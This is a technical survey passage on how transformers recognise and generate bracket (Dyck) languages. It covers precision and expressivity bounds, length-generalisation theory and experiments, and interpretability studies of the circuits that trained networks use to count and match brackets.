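At position 5, the candidates for the head's attention are positions 2 and 4. The score contains the term −sin(angle of i − angle of j), which is higher for closer positions. With c = 1, this term is −0.26 for position 2 and −0.05 for position 4, so the head attends to position 4.

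After the first error in a string, later comparisons may be unreliable, because they rely on nesting depths that no longer correspond to a proper list of open brackets. This doesn't affect the result, because the network always detects the first error correctly, and one error is enough to reject the string.

Hayakawa and Sato's three-layer generator only has to look up the next closing bracket. Without a start symbol, the method requires the first two symbols to be different. They then get a nine-layer network that recognises Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For two types of bracket, the guaranteed probability is only one half.

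| | Task | Layers | Width | Precision | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | generates Dyck-k | 2 | about log k | about log n bits | i/n, i/n³ and n |
| Hayakawa and Sato | generates Dyck-k | 3 | about log k | exact | mask and start symbol |
| Hayakawa and Sato | recognises Dyck-k | 5 | about log k | exact | mask and start symbol |

### Does one network work at every length?

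In layer four of the five-layer recogniser, a constant C multiplies the part of the score that compares nesting depths, so that it outweighs the preference for closer positions. Hayakawa and Sato ask for C to be "sufficiently large", but how large depends on the nesting depth. For example, suppose c = 1 and the string is 101 opening brackets, then many copies of `()`, then one closing bracket. At the last bracket, the head should read the opening bracket at position 101. The opening brackets in the copies of `()` are at the wrong depth, 102, but before multiplication by C their depth comparison is lower by only about five billionths. The closest of them also gains almost 0.01 from the preference for closer positions, so the head reads the wrong bracket unless C is above about two million. In strings of this form, the required value grows roughly with the cube of the nesting depth. The construction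 therefore gives a suitable network for each maximum length but not one network for all lengths.

A different idealisation of attention removes this dependence. Some heads average and others select one position, with exact ties going to the rightmost, as in the star-free networks. Ordinary softmax has no such rule for ties. With exact numbers, all opening brackets at the right nesting depth share the top score, and the head selects the latest of them without any term for position. No constant has to grow, and a single network with a fixed number of layers recognises Dyck-k at every length.

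Hayakawa and Sato acknowledge that they assume infinite precision and that low-precision formats may not support the construction. With c = 1, the depth comparison fails in 16-bit half precision from nesting depth 7 onwards, because the score for a neighbouring depth rounds to 1. A larger c would raise this depth limit.

### The assumption that makes the difference

The recognisers for Dyck-1 and Dyck-k both start by counting with uniform attention. They differ in whether the count itself can affect where a later layer attends. With fixed precision outside attention, the network must reduce each count to one of a fixed number of values, such as "negative" or "not negative", before the next layer can use it. The constructions for Dyck-k keep the count as the direction of a vector, and each nesting depth produces a different query.

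In the model that Huang and colleagues analyse, the vectors can hold exact numbers, but the network rounds attention scores to a fixed number of fractional bits. This rounding makes the scores for large neighbouring depths identical, so the logarithmic bound still holds.

We can also put a lower bound on the precision a network needs. Suppose it has a fixed number of layers and heads, vectors of fixed width w, and p bits per number, including each term in the attention sums. Each head can then form at most 2^(pw) different queries. For each query, Alice can send Bob the two attention sums over her half, using a number of bits proportional to p + log N. The whole message must contain at least N bits, so p must grow at least in proportion to log N. This holds for any position encoding, and also for generators, since Bob can check whether each of his closing brackets was a legal next symbol.

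The two-layer generator by Yao and colleagues uses a number of bits of precision proportional to log n, which is within a constant factor of the minimum. Whether a network of fixed size can handle two or more bracket types therefore depends on whether the precision available to attention grows with the logarithm of the length.

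## What transformers trained on brackets learn

The hand-built recognisers prove that suitable parameters exist, but training has to find them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to fit a finite set of examples, and the trained model may work only on strings like those examples. The usual check is length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on strings longer than any in the training set.

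### What an idealised learner would find

Huang and colleagues prove that a certain idealised learner generalises to longer strings on every language that C-RASP can define. That includes Dyck-1 and every Dyck-(k,D). For each length n, the learner does the following:

1. It sees the correct output for every possible string of up to n/2 symbols.
2. It considers all transformers that can read n symbols and that reproduce those outputs without any mistake.
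3. Among these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. Complexity is a sum that includes the number of layers and heads, the number of bits per parameter, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention scores that come from positions alone.

If C-RASP can define the language, then for every large enough n, every transformer the learner picks with a training length of n/2 is correct on all strings of up to n symbols. The same proof works for any training length that keeps growing as n grows.

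The proof depends on the learner having only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Some correct solution has a fixed complexity, so the learner never picks a transformer much more complex than that. Infinitely many transformers are within this limit, but they carry out only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

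The transformers in this theorem differ slightly from ordinary ones. They multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, have no layer normalisation, and may use a function that jumps from 0 to 1 in their feed-forward part. They must also process a string in the same way wherever it appears in a longer context. For languages that need no tests on positions, such as Dyck-1, the result also holds for transformers without position encodings. For Dyck-2, which C-RASP cannot define, the learner must choose increasingly complex transformers as n grows.

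Real training departs much further from the first and third steps. One type of bracket gives about 56 quadrillion balanced strings of 32 pairs, and a typical experiment uses a few thousand. Gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't search for the least complex solution. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep the position penalty small, so ordinary training has a similar bias towards a small penalty. They leave the effects of limited data and of the training process as open problems.

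### How long do the training strings have to be?

The theorem does not specify the length at which the learner starts to succeed. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate this length for C-RASP in general, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Their learner is given an upper limit on the size of the correct program and the correct label for every string up to some length N. N is large enough if any two programs within the size limit that define different languages disagree on some string of length at most N.

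Suppose an algorithm could calculate a sufficient N from the size limit. We could then decide whether a program accepts any string by calculating N for programs of its size and running it on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would agree up to length N with a program that rejects everything, so it would have to reject everything too. As we have seen, no algorithm can decide this for programs with two levels of counting, so none can calculate N. C-RASP programs and transformers with fixed precision outside attention are equivalent level for level, so the result also covers two-layer transformers of that class.

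The theorem does not imply that Dyck-1 needs enormously long training strings. Each size limit allows only finitely many programs, so a sufficient training length N exists, but no single method can find it for every size limit. A learner that prefers small programs only has to rule out the wrong programs that are no larger than the smallest correct one for Dyck-1, and some fixed length is enough to do this. The theorem does not establish whether that length is 10 or 10 million.

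Dyck-(1,20) and Dyck-1 contain the same strings up to length 41, so no amount of data on strings of up to 40 brackets can distinguish the two. The learner settles on Dyck-1 only because it prefers small programs, and the program without a nesting limit is simpler. A trained network is not guaranteed to do the same.

In 2025, Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li found bounds for two smaller classes: programs with one level of counting, and a restricted class of programs with two levels. The restricted class lacks constants like the 4 in "at most 4 open brackets", and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that it cannot define bounded nesting.

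Zetzsche and colleagues show that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in program size for programs with one level of counting and for positive programs, which cannot subtract. This helps explain a puzzling result on PARITY. If strings contain at most 2k ones, C-RASP can check whether the number of ones is even by listing the k + 1 cases, so transformers should generalise, but in experiments they fail at moderate k. The program grows in proportion to k, so the bound allows the number of examples to grow exponentially with k. By contrast, a program for "more than k ones" needs only about log k symbols, and trained networks generalise almost perfectly on that task. The usual program for Dyck-1 is in neither class, since it has two levels of counting and compares two growing counts. Dyck-(1,1) is also outside both, although Zetzsche and colleagues note that a small length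 bound exists for it.

The number of training strings a transformer needs also depends on their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the two jointly for transformers with fixed precision throughout, and find that longer training strings can be exponentially more useful than additional ones. If the strings are barely long enough to show all the relevant behaviour, very few of them show it, so with an alphabet of s symbols and a critical length C, the learner may need on the order of s^C examples. The guarantee doesn't extend to brackets, because these transformers cannot recognise even Dyck-(1,1).

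### Training and testing at the same size

Altabaa and colleagues ran the broadest of these bracket experiments. The network predicts the next symbol at the start of a balanced string and after every bracket. They chose prediction over recognition because it is hard to design invalid strings that a network cannot reject by some shortcut. A string counts as correct only if the network predicts the exact set of legal next symbols at all 2n + 1 positions, where n is the number of bracket pairs. They drew the strings uniformly from all balanced strings of the required size and nesting limit.

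In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested each network on strings of a single size: 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 pairs. The network is a causal transformer with four layers, four attention heads, vectors of width 256 and rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For each size, they tried five amounts of training data, from 256 to 65,536 strings, and five seeds, which fix the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Every run took 2,048 training steps. A size counts as solved if at least one network trained at that size gets 90% of 8,192 new strings completely right.

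When nesting was limited to 4 levels, the networks solved Dyck-1 (one bracket type) and Dyck-2 (two bracket types) at every size tested. Without a limit, they solved both only up to 64 bracket pairs.

On Dyck-1 at 128 pairs and above, the networks that failed got 20% to 33% of the strings right. A network could do about as well by ignoring the brackets and always predicting that the string becomes balanced only at its end, since this is true of about a quarter of all balanced strings. These networks had probably not learned to detect when the count returns to zero.

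The training strings may partly explain this. A random balanced string of 256 pairs returns to depth 0 only about three times on average, including at its end. At almost every other position, both opening and closing brackets are legal, so training includes few of the cases that matter, where only one is. With a nesting limit of 4, a string of the same length is at depth 0 about 43 times and at depth 4 about as often.

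### Testing on longer strings

In the second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of sizes from 8 to 32 pairs and tested it on up to 256. They combined three network sizes (two, four and eight layers) with nine ways of handling positions, including none, and used five seeds for each of the 27 configurations, for a total of 135 runs per language. Each run used 8,192 training strings. A run succeeded only if its network got at least 90% of the strings right at every tested size.

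| Language | Definable in C-RASP | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,4) | yes | solved at every size | no run succeeded |
| Dyck-(2,4) | yes | solved at every size | no run succeeded |
| Dyck-1 | yes | solved up to 64 pairs | one run of 135 succeeded |
| Dyck-2 | no | solved up to 64 pairs | no run succeeded |

The successful network had four layers, vectors of width 128 and no position encoding, with an extra start token in front of the string. This is close to the kind of transformer that C-RASP describes. The network also handled much deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Random balanced strings of 32 pairs have an average maximum depth of about 9, and those of 256 pairs about 27. But the other four seeds of the same configuration failed, so a suitable architecture does not make success likely.

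Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal reported in 2020 that transformers without position encodings generalise to longer strings on Dyck-1. Only one run in 135 passed the newer test, but that test is demanding, since it requires a perfect prediction at each of 513 positions after training on strings an eighth as long.

Of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compare, C-RASP best predicts which tasks generalise to longer inputs, with 13 of 16 correct. Two of its three misses are Dyck-(1,4) and Dyck-(2,4). The Dyck-(1,4) miss is surprising at first, because a network that can track the count for Dyck-1 only has to add a check for the upper limit.

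The frequent visits to depths 0 and 4 may help in training, but they are a likely cause of trouble here. If a network is right 99% of the time at such positions and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three returns to zero right in 97% of unbounded strings. With a nesting limit of 4, it has to get about 86 such positions right, and it does so in only 42% of strings. These positions are also hard to tell from their neighbours in a long string, because depths 3 and 4 differ by only 1/500 when a head averages over 500 brackets.

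### Two experiments that seem to disagree about bounded nesting

Huang and colleagues tested their prediction on 17 regular languages from the benchmark that Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal assembled in 2020, which includes brackets of one type with limited nesting. They found programs for 13 of the languages in a version of C-RASP that can also test nearby and periodic positions, and proved that no such programs exist for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages but failed to do so on the other four.

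Li and Cotterell got a different result. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, with five seeds and three learning rates. The best of the 15 runs reached 87.7% on Dyck-(1,1) and 83.4% on Dyck-(1,2). The averages were 71.5% and 64.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on both languages in its best runs, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

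| | Huang and colleagues | Li and Cotterell | Altabaa and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training string | 50 symbols | 40 symbols | 64 brackets |
| Longest test string | 150 symbols | 500 symbols | 512 brackets |
| Ratio of the two | 3 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Can a position attend to itself? | yes | no | yes |
| Position encoding | none, or learned | none | none, or one of several kinds |
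| Task | predict the legal next symbols | accept or reject | predict the legal next symbols |
| Test strings | valid only | valid, or valid with one bracket flipped | valid only |
| A string is correct if | every prediction is right | the verdict is right | every prediction is right |
| Bounded nesting | generalises | does not | does not |

The mask probably doesn't explain the difference. Li and Cotterell's strict mask makes their networks more expressive, and it helped in practice on the strings that begin with two *b*'s, where the best run with a strict mask reached 100% and the best with an ordinary mask reached 95.8%. Position encodings don't explain the difference either, because Huang and colleagues also succeeded without them on the languages that C-RASP can define without position tests, which include bounded nesting. Huang and colleagues also scored each string more strictly, counting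 it as wrong if any prediction in it was wrong.

An important difference between the tasks is that only Li and Cotterell's networks had to reject invalid strings. Each invalid string was a valid one with one bracket flipped, which changes the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets by 2. Every invalid string therefore had unequal totals, so a network could have scored 100% by comparing them, without checking the order of the brackets.

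Even this shortcut gets harder with length. If opening brackets count as 1 and closing ones as −1, the average over a valid string is 0, and the average over an invalid one is 2/n or −2/n. The gap is 0.05 at length 40 and 0.004 at length 500. A network that accepts whenever the average is within 0.01 of zero makes no mistakes on the training strings, but it accepts every invalid string of more than 200 brackets. Li and Cotterell do not report whether their networks did this, but such a simple rule could produce a score well above 50% and well below 100%.

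The disagreement is probably mainly due to the length of the test strings. The second experiment by Altabaa and colleagues used a similar mask, task and scoring to that of Huang and colleagues, but its test strings were much longer, and its networks also failed on bounded nesting. Li and Cotterell suggest length as the explanation for a similar conflict. Their networks reached at most 83.3% on aⁿbⁿ, although Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal had reported success on the related language aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also expect trained transformers to perform worse once the strings are long enough.

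However, the comparison is not controlled, because the experiments also differ in network size, training time and nesting limit. Huang and colleagues tried increasingly complex settings until one worked well on strings of up to 100 symbols, so they chose their networks partly for their performance on strings longer than those in training. Li and Cotterell used one architecture, with five layers and vectors of width 64. To settle the matter, someone would have to test one set of trained networks, varying only the length and type of the test strings.

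### No solution, or none found?

For brackets of one type, at the lengths in these experiments, parameters that solve the task exist, and the networks that failed did so because training didn't find them. Predicting the legal next symbols takes one level of counting, with or without a nesting limit, and the networks that failed on Dyck-1 at 128 pairs had four layers. Their rotary encoding didn't rule out a solution, since a head whose queries are all zero gives every position equal weight regardless of the encoding. The numerical format didn't rule one out either, since the one network that succeeded at 256 pairs used the same 16-bit mixed-precision training and was half as wide.

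The results on Dyck-2 are harder to interpret. No C-RASP program defines Dyck-2, so the theory predicts failure on longer strings. But no run succeeded on Dyck-(2,4) either, which C-RASP can define. Since training also failed where a solution exists, the failure on Dyck-2 is only weak evidence that the lack of a solution was the cause. The failure at a single size of 128 pairs is even less informative, because the impossibility proof is about one network that must handle all lengths. There are constructions for any fixed length, but they need very precise attention, and it is unclear whether a transformer with four layers of width 256 can learn one.

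Altabaa and colleagues give a clearer example of a correct prediction with the wrong explanation. Several theories predict that transformers fail on PARITY because they cannot express it. At length 8 there are only 256 possible inputs, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so the same inputs appeared many times. Even so, the networks' accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, since the networks didn't fit even their training data.

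Changing the training signal can also reveal a solution that training had missed. Small transformers failed to learn to check whether a particular edge appears in a list of graph edges when only the final answer had a label. When Altabaa and colleagues moved the question to the front and labelled every edge, the networks learned the task at almost every size. This remedy is not available for brackets, because the networks already get a label at every position.

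### Pretrained language models

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the bracket task to five language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the rules, gave three solved examples of 12 pairs and then presented a new balanced string of 8 to 128 pairs. The model had to list the legal next symbols for every prefix of the string. There were 128 test strings per size, and a language counted as solved if at least one model got 90% of the answers completely right at 128 pairs. (Gemini 2.5 Flash did not take the test on two bracket types with limited nesting.)

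With reasoning switched off, no model solved any of the four languages in the table above. Altabaa and colleagues then tested GPT-5 with medium reasoning. It solved most of their tasks up to the largest size, including many it had failed before, but the bracket languages were among the exceptions.

They think the output format is the likely cause of these failures. For a string of 128 pairs, the answer is 257 lists in the right order. To get 90% of such answers completely right, a model can make only about one mistake in every 2,400 lists. It can also fail by skipping or repeating an entry, even if it tracks the nesting correctly. The format also weakens the link to the theorems. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and can use what it has already written, so even without reasoning it isn't limited to the single pass that the theorems describe.

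The test therefore doesn't show whether these models can tell a balanced string from an unbalanced one, which would take a one-word answer.

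## How trained networks keep track of brackets

Some of the hand-built recognisers count brackets by averaging over the whole prefix, while others match them by attending to the opening bracket that has to close next. We can't tell from test scores which method a trained network uses, because both give the same answers on ordinary test strings. Researchers therefore look inside the network and change something there to see whether the answer changes. They have found counting in some trained networks and matching in others, as well as simpler rules that work only on strings like the training data.

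### A counting circuit in a model of Python code

Computations in an ordinary network are hard to trace because almost every number depends on almost every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, this left about one weight in a thousand.

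For each of 20 small tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They fixed the output of everything else at its average value, so it carried no information about the input. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same training loss.

In one task, the model has to close a Python list. The right answer is `]` for a flat list such as `[1, 2` and `]]` for a nested one such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4`. The circuit for this has three steps:

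1. The embedding of `[` sets three numbers that mark the token as an opening bracket. An early attention head adds them up into a single value, which serves as a detector for opening brackets.
2. That head gives every token nearly the same weight, so its output is the average of the detector over everything the model has read so far.
3. A head two layers later turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the average as its query, and it has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens' scores but adds nothing to the output. In a flat list the average is low, so the sink takes almost all the weight and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list the tokens' scores exceed the sink's, and the head's output makes the model predict `]]`.

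The trained network thus learned an averaging step much like the one in the compiled counting network. But the circuit has no detector for closing brackets, so it measures how common opening brackets are, not how many are still open. On typical short lists, these two quantities are correlated.

Gao and colleagues used this description to predict how the model would fail. They put a comment with an unmatched `[` in front of a flat list, and the model wrongly predicted `]]`. When they made a nested list very long, the average fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and the model wrongly predicted `]`. The isolated circuit, the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this second mistake.

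A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket, a nested list has two, and the threshold is 1/40. After n tokens, the averages are 1/n and 2/n. The flat list is below the threshold only if n is more than 40, and the nested list is above it only if n is less than 80, so the circuit classifies both correctly only when n is between 40 and 80.

The compiled recogniser for Dyck-1 also works with an average that shrinks like 1/n, but it uses only the sign of the average, which dividing by n does not change. The trained circuit fails much sooner, because its average crosses a fixed positive threshold at ordinary lengths. A network could avoid this by giving the start symbol the value −2, as in the compiled test for #[Q_a] ≥ 2. The trained network didn't learn this solution, perhaps because most lists in the training data were short.

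The dense models' failure suggests that they average too, but this evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues did not trace a bracket circuit in them. The researchers also simplified the sparse circuit slightly by removing another layer that repeats the averaging and strengthens the result, and rescaling the first average to compensate.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of counting in dense networks. They translate a small trained transformer into a program in a dialect of RASP, then delete parts of the program. They consider the result faithful if its predictions match the network's at every position on at least 90% of inputs. Networks that generalised to longer strings often yielded short programs, including ones that count brackets in languages with bounded nesting. The method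 did not work on networks that failed to generalise, which suggests that those networks do not run a simple program. However, the method also requires that a linear map can replace layer normalisation, which tends to be possible in the networks that generalise, so the failures may be due to this requirement instead.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A network that counts brackets may still ignore their order. *Patterning* (2026) describes transformers that learn to classify strings of round brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data contain no strings with equal totals but the wrong order, such as `))((`, so two rules fit the data perfectly: "equal totals", which requires only the balance condition, and "properly nested", which also requires the prefix condition.

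Earlier experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) showed that separately trained networks fall into two groups, one for each rule. The architecture, the regularisation and the random starting parameters affect how many networks end up in each group. In the counting logic, the first rule needs one level of counting and the second needs two. A perfect score on such data doesn't show that a network has learned the second level.

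### Finding the opening bracket

With several bracket types, a network also has to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, which is the top of the stack in the textbook algorithm. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10). When a closing bracket came at least 10 positions after its opening bracket, the networks predicted it with 98.2% to 100% accuracy, depending on their width.

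In layer one, attention spreads over much of the string. In layer two, 98% to 99.7% of the attention at each closing bracket goes to the top of the stack, where uniform attention would put about 1.3%. This looks like bracket matching, but the attention pattern alone does not prove that the network relies on it.

The three researchers therefore compared two kinds of test. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity, such as nesting depth, from the network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the quantity is decodable. An intervention removes the information, and the resulting drop in accuracy shows whether the network uses it. They applied both tests to nesting depth, the top of the stack, and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

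| Quantity | How well a probe recovers it | Change in long-distance accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | correlation of 0.67 | none |
| Tree distance | correlation of 0.35 | none, for a two-dimensional subspace |
| Top of the stack | 100% correct | −97 percentage points |

The last figure comes from blocking layer two's attention to the top of the stack, in harder variants with up to 40 bracket types and a nesting limit of up to 18. Blocking attention to a random position instead lowered performance by only 1.4 points. For tree distance, removing two random dimensions did more damage than removing the two the probe had identified, with an average drop of about 20 points.

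The network probably uses nesting depth to decide where to attend. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of layer two, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The earlier test doesn't rule this out, because the probes read vectors from the last layer, where attention has already found the opening bracket and the network may no longer need the depth.

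Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar mechanism in networks of the same shape trained on the same language. Layer one counts, attending broadly to compute the nesting depth, and layer two uses that depth to match each closing bracket with the most recent unclosed one. This is close to the construction by Yao and colleagues that computes depth first and then matches.

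The layers' roles can vary between training runs. One of Sharma and colleagues' runs reached comparable accuracy with the specialised attention in layer one instead of layer two. They also found differences between runs in a small test on English-like sentences, where the network had to make a verb agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. In three of four runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in layer two reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when they blocked it in both layers.

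### Different attention patterns, same answers

Wen and colleagues prove that a network can handle brackets nested to a bounded depth without attending to the top of the stack. They consider two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out in the second layer's attention output.

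Suppose we insert many copies of `()` into a prefix. They do not change which bracket has to close next, but if each pair contributes even a small vector, the total grows with the number of pairs. Layer normalisation then scales the sum back to a fixed length, which shrinks the contribution of the unclosed brackets as pairs are added. Eventually the prediction hardly depends on those brackets, and the network can no longer predict whether `)` or `]` should come next.

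Many attention patterns, including uniform attention, allow this cancellation. For example, the network can keep a separate coordinate for each combination of bracket type and nesting depth, like the counts in the C-RASP program for bounded nesting. Matched pairs then cancel, leaving only the open brackets, and a feed-forward network can read off which bracket must close next. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, it reached more than 99% accuracy.

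Ordinary training didn't consistently produce attention patterns that match brackets. Two-layer networks trained on Dyck-(2,4) from 40 random starting points all reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not single out the top of the stack. The average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The patterns of two successful networks therefore differed almost as much as two random patterns.

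This seems to conflict with the sharply focused attention in the other two studies, but the tasks differ.

| | Wen and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(2,4) | Dyck-(20,10) | Dyck-(20,10) |
| Width of the vectors | 50 | 32 | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Combinations of type and depth | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Layer-two attention | varies, mostly not on the top of the stack | mostly on the top of the stack | almost entirely on the top of the stack |

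The number of combinations of bracket type and depth may explain why the results differ. A network of width 50 has plenty of room to keep a separate count for each of 8 combinations. A network of width 16 to 64 doesn't have room for 200 separate counts, but matching only requires it to copy one bracket type. The studies also differ in the length and number of their training strings, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the number of bracket types.

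The cancellation condition also helps explain failures on longer strings. Wen and colleagues tested their networks on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and accuracy was far from perfect. They then added a training penalty for any change in output caused by putting a block of matched brackets in front of a string. After this training, matched pairs cancelled better and accuracy on long strings rose.

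The paper also warns more broadly that inspecting one part of a network can mislead us about the whole, and it proves a version of this claim for weights. For any one weight matrix in a sufficiently large random network, we can prune the network in two ways that leave the same pruned version of that matrix but compute different functions.

### When a simplified model misleads

Even when attention finds the top of the stack, a simplified description of that attention can fail on new kinds of strings. Friedman and colleagues tested this by replacing layer two's attention with simpler versions and checking whether the network still made the same predictions.

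One simplified version of the network reduced the queries and keys from 32 dimensions to a few. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original network's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

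When the simplified network attended to the wrong nesting depth, it was usually off by two, which suggests that the simplification lost information that separates depths of the same parity. The main dimensions of the queries and keys show whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but they separate depths 4 and 6, for instance, less clearly. The finer distinctions are in dimensions that vary less across the training data, so a simplification that keeps only the dimensions that vary most discards them.

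Another version of the network put all of its attention on the position with the highest score, which resembles the unique hard attention of the theory. This version worked well on new patterns. On strings that nested more deeply than the training data, it did slightly better than the original network, which was right about 75% of the time. The original often gave the right position the highest score but also gave too much weight to others. The simplified network would therefore lead us to overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

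Friedman and colleagues repeated the first test on models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions were again less faithful to the originals on the new languages, especially for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, possibly because other features of real code also help predict the type of a bracket.

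### Closing brackets in code

Pretrained language models are trained on more than bracket strings, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean they have lost track of the nesting. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on nested strings with four bracket types. When the next symbol was a closing bracket, the model predicted it only 59.5% of the time, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets that were also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

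In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to close all the open brackets in short lines of Python, such as `print(str(str(123`. Each line has one to four open brackets. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so the model has to choose the one right token in a single step. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not describe current ones.

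| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Size alone does not explain these results. GPT-2 XL is the largest of the four GPT-2 models, but it never closed three brackets correctly, while GPT-2 Medium nearly always did.

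To find out what goes wrong, Rai and colleagues looked at the attention heads and feed-forward neurons separately. Each adds a vector to the final position, and the model's prediction depends on the sum. They converted each vector into scores for the four closing tokens to see which answer each component promoted.

Most components that did well were reliable for only one number of brackets. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for one number, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, whereas the whole model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open. The causal mask prevents the vector at that name from containing information about later brackets, so the head must get the number from the other tokens it reads or from how it divides its attention. The study does not trace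 this further.

Feed-forward neurons are less flexible because each can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector. One neuron in CodeLlama can raise the score of `)` or the scores of both `)))` and `))))`. It correctly favours `)` when one bracket is open, but when four are open it raises the score of `)))` as well as `))))`. Many components likewise support the right answer and some wrong ones at the same time. Even models that fail contain the reliable heads, but the combined effect of the other components outweighs them.

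If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the reliable heads should fix the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, accuracy reached about 100% in every case except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening neurons had little effect, particularly in the smaller models.

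Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to the models' other coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1% and changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one point.

These experiments are good evidence that the models contained the right answer but did not use it, and weaker evidence that any head counts brackets in general. The prompts differ only in the number that the code prints and in how many brackets are open, so a head could succeed by recognising four familiar patterns. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit of their method.

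### Training on brackets before English

Learning to track nesting in bracket strings might also help a network learn a human language. Hu and colleagues tested this by training models first on a formal language and then on English. They expected the best results from formal languages that have nested or crossing dependencies and that C-RASP can define, because transformers should learn those in a way that generalises to longer strings.

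One study compared Dyck-1, Dyck-64, Shuffle-Dyck-64 and a copying language, in which each string is a sequence followed by a copy of itself. The three bracket languages had the same distribution of nesting depths. Each model had 160 million parameters and trained on one of these languages for 500 to 4,000 steps, then on English web text for 10,000 steps.

| First training language | Definable in C-RASP | Effect on the later English loss |
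|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck-64 | yes | largest improvement |
| Dyck-64 | no | second-largest improvement |
| Dyck-1 | yes | smaller improvement |
| Copying | no | no improvement at any duration |

Extra training on Dyck-64 or Shuffle-Dyck-64, which each have 64 bracket types, helped more than the same kind of training on English, while training on random strings made the later loss worse. Too much bracket training also did harm. The best amount was about 500 steps for Shuffle-Dyck-64 and about 1,000 for Dyck-64.

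The results support the hypothesis only in part. The networks did best on a language that is definable in C-RASP and worst on one that is not, but they did better on Dyck-64, which is not definable, than on Dyck-1, which is. The number of symbols may matter, since Dyck-1 has two and the other languages have 128. Deep nesting was also rare in the training strings, so a network could do well on most of the Dyck-64 data with a method that handles only bounded nesting, and C-RASP can define such a method.

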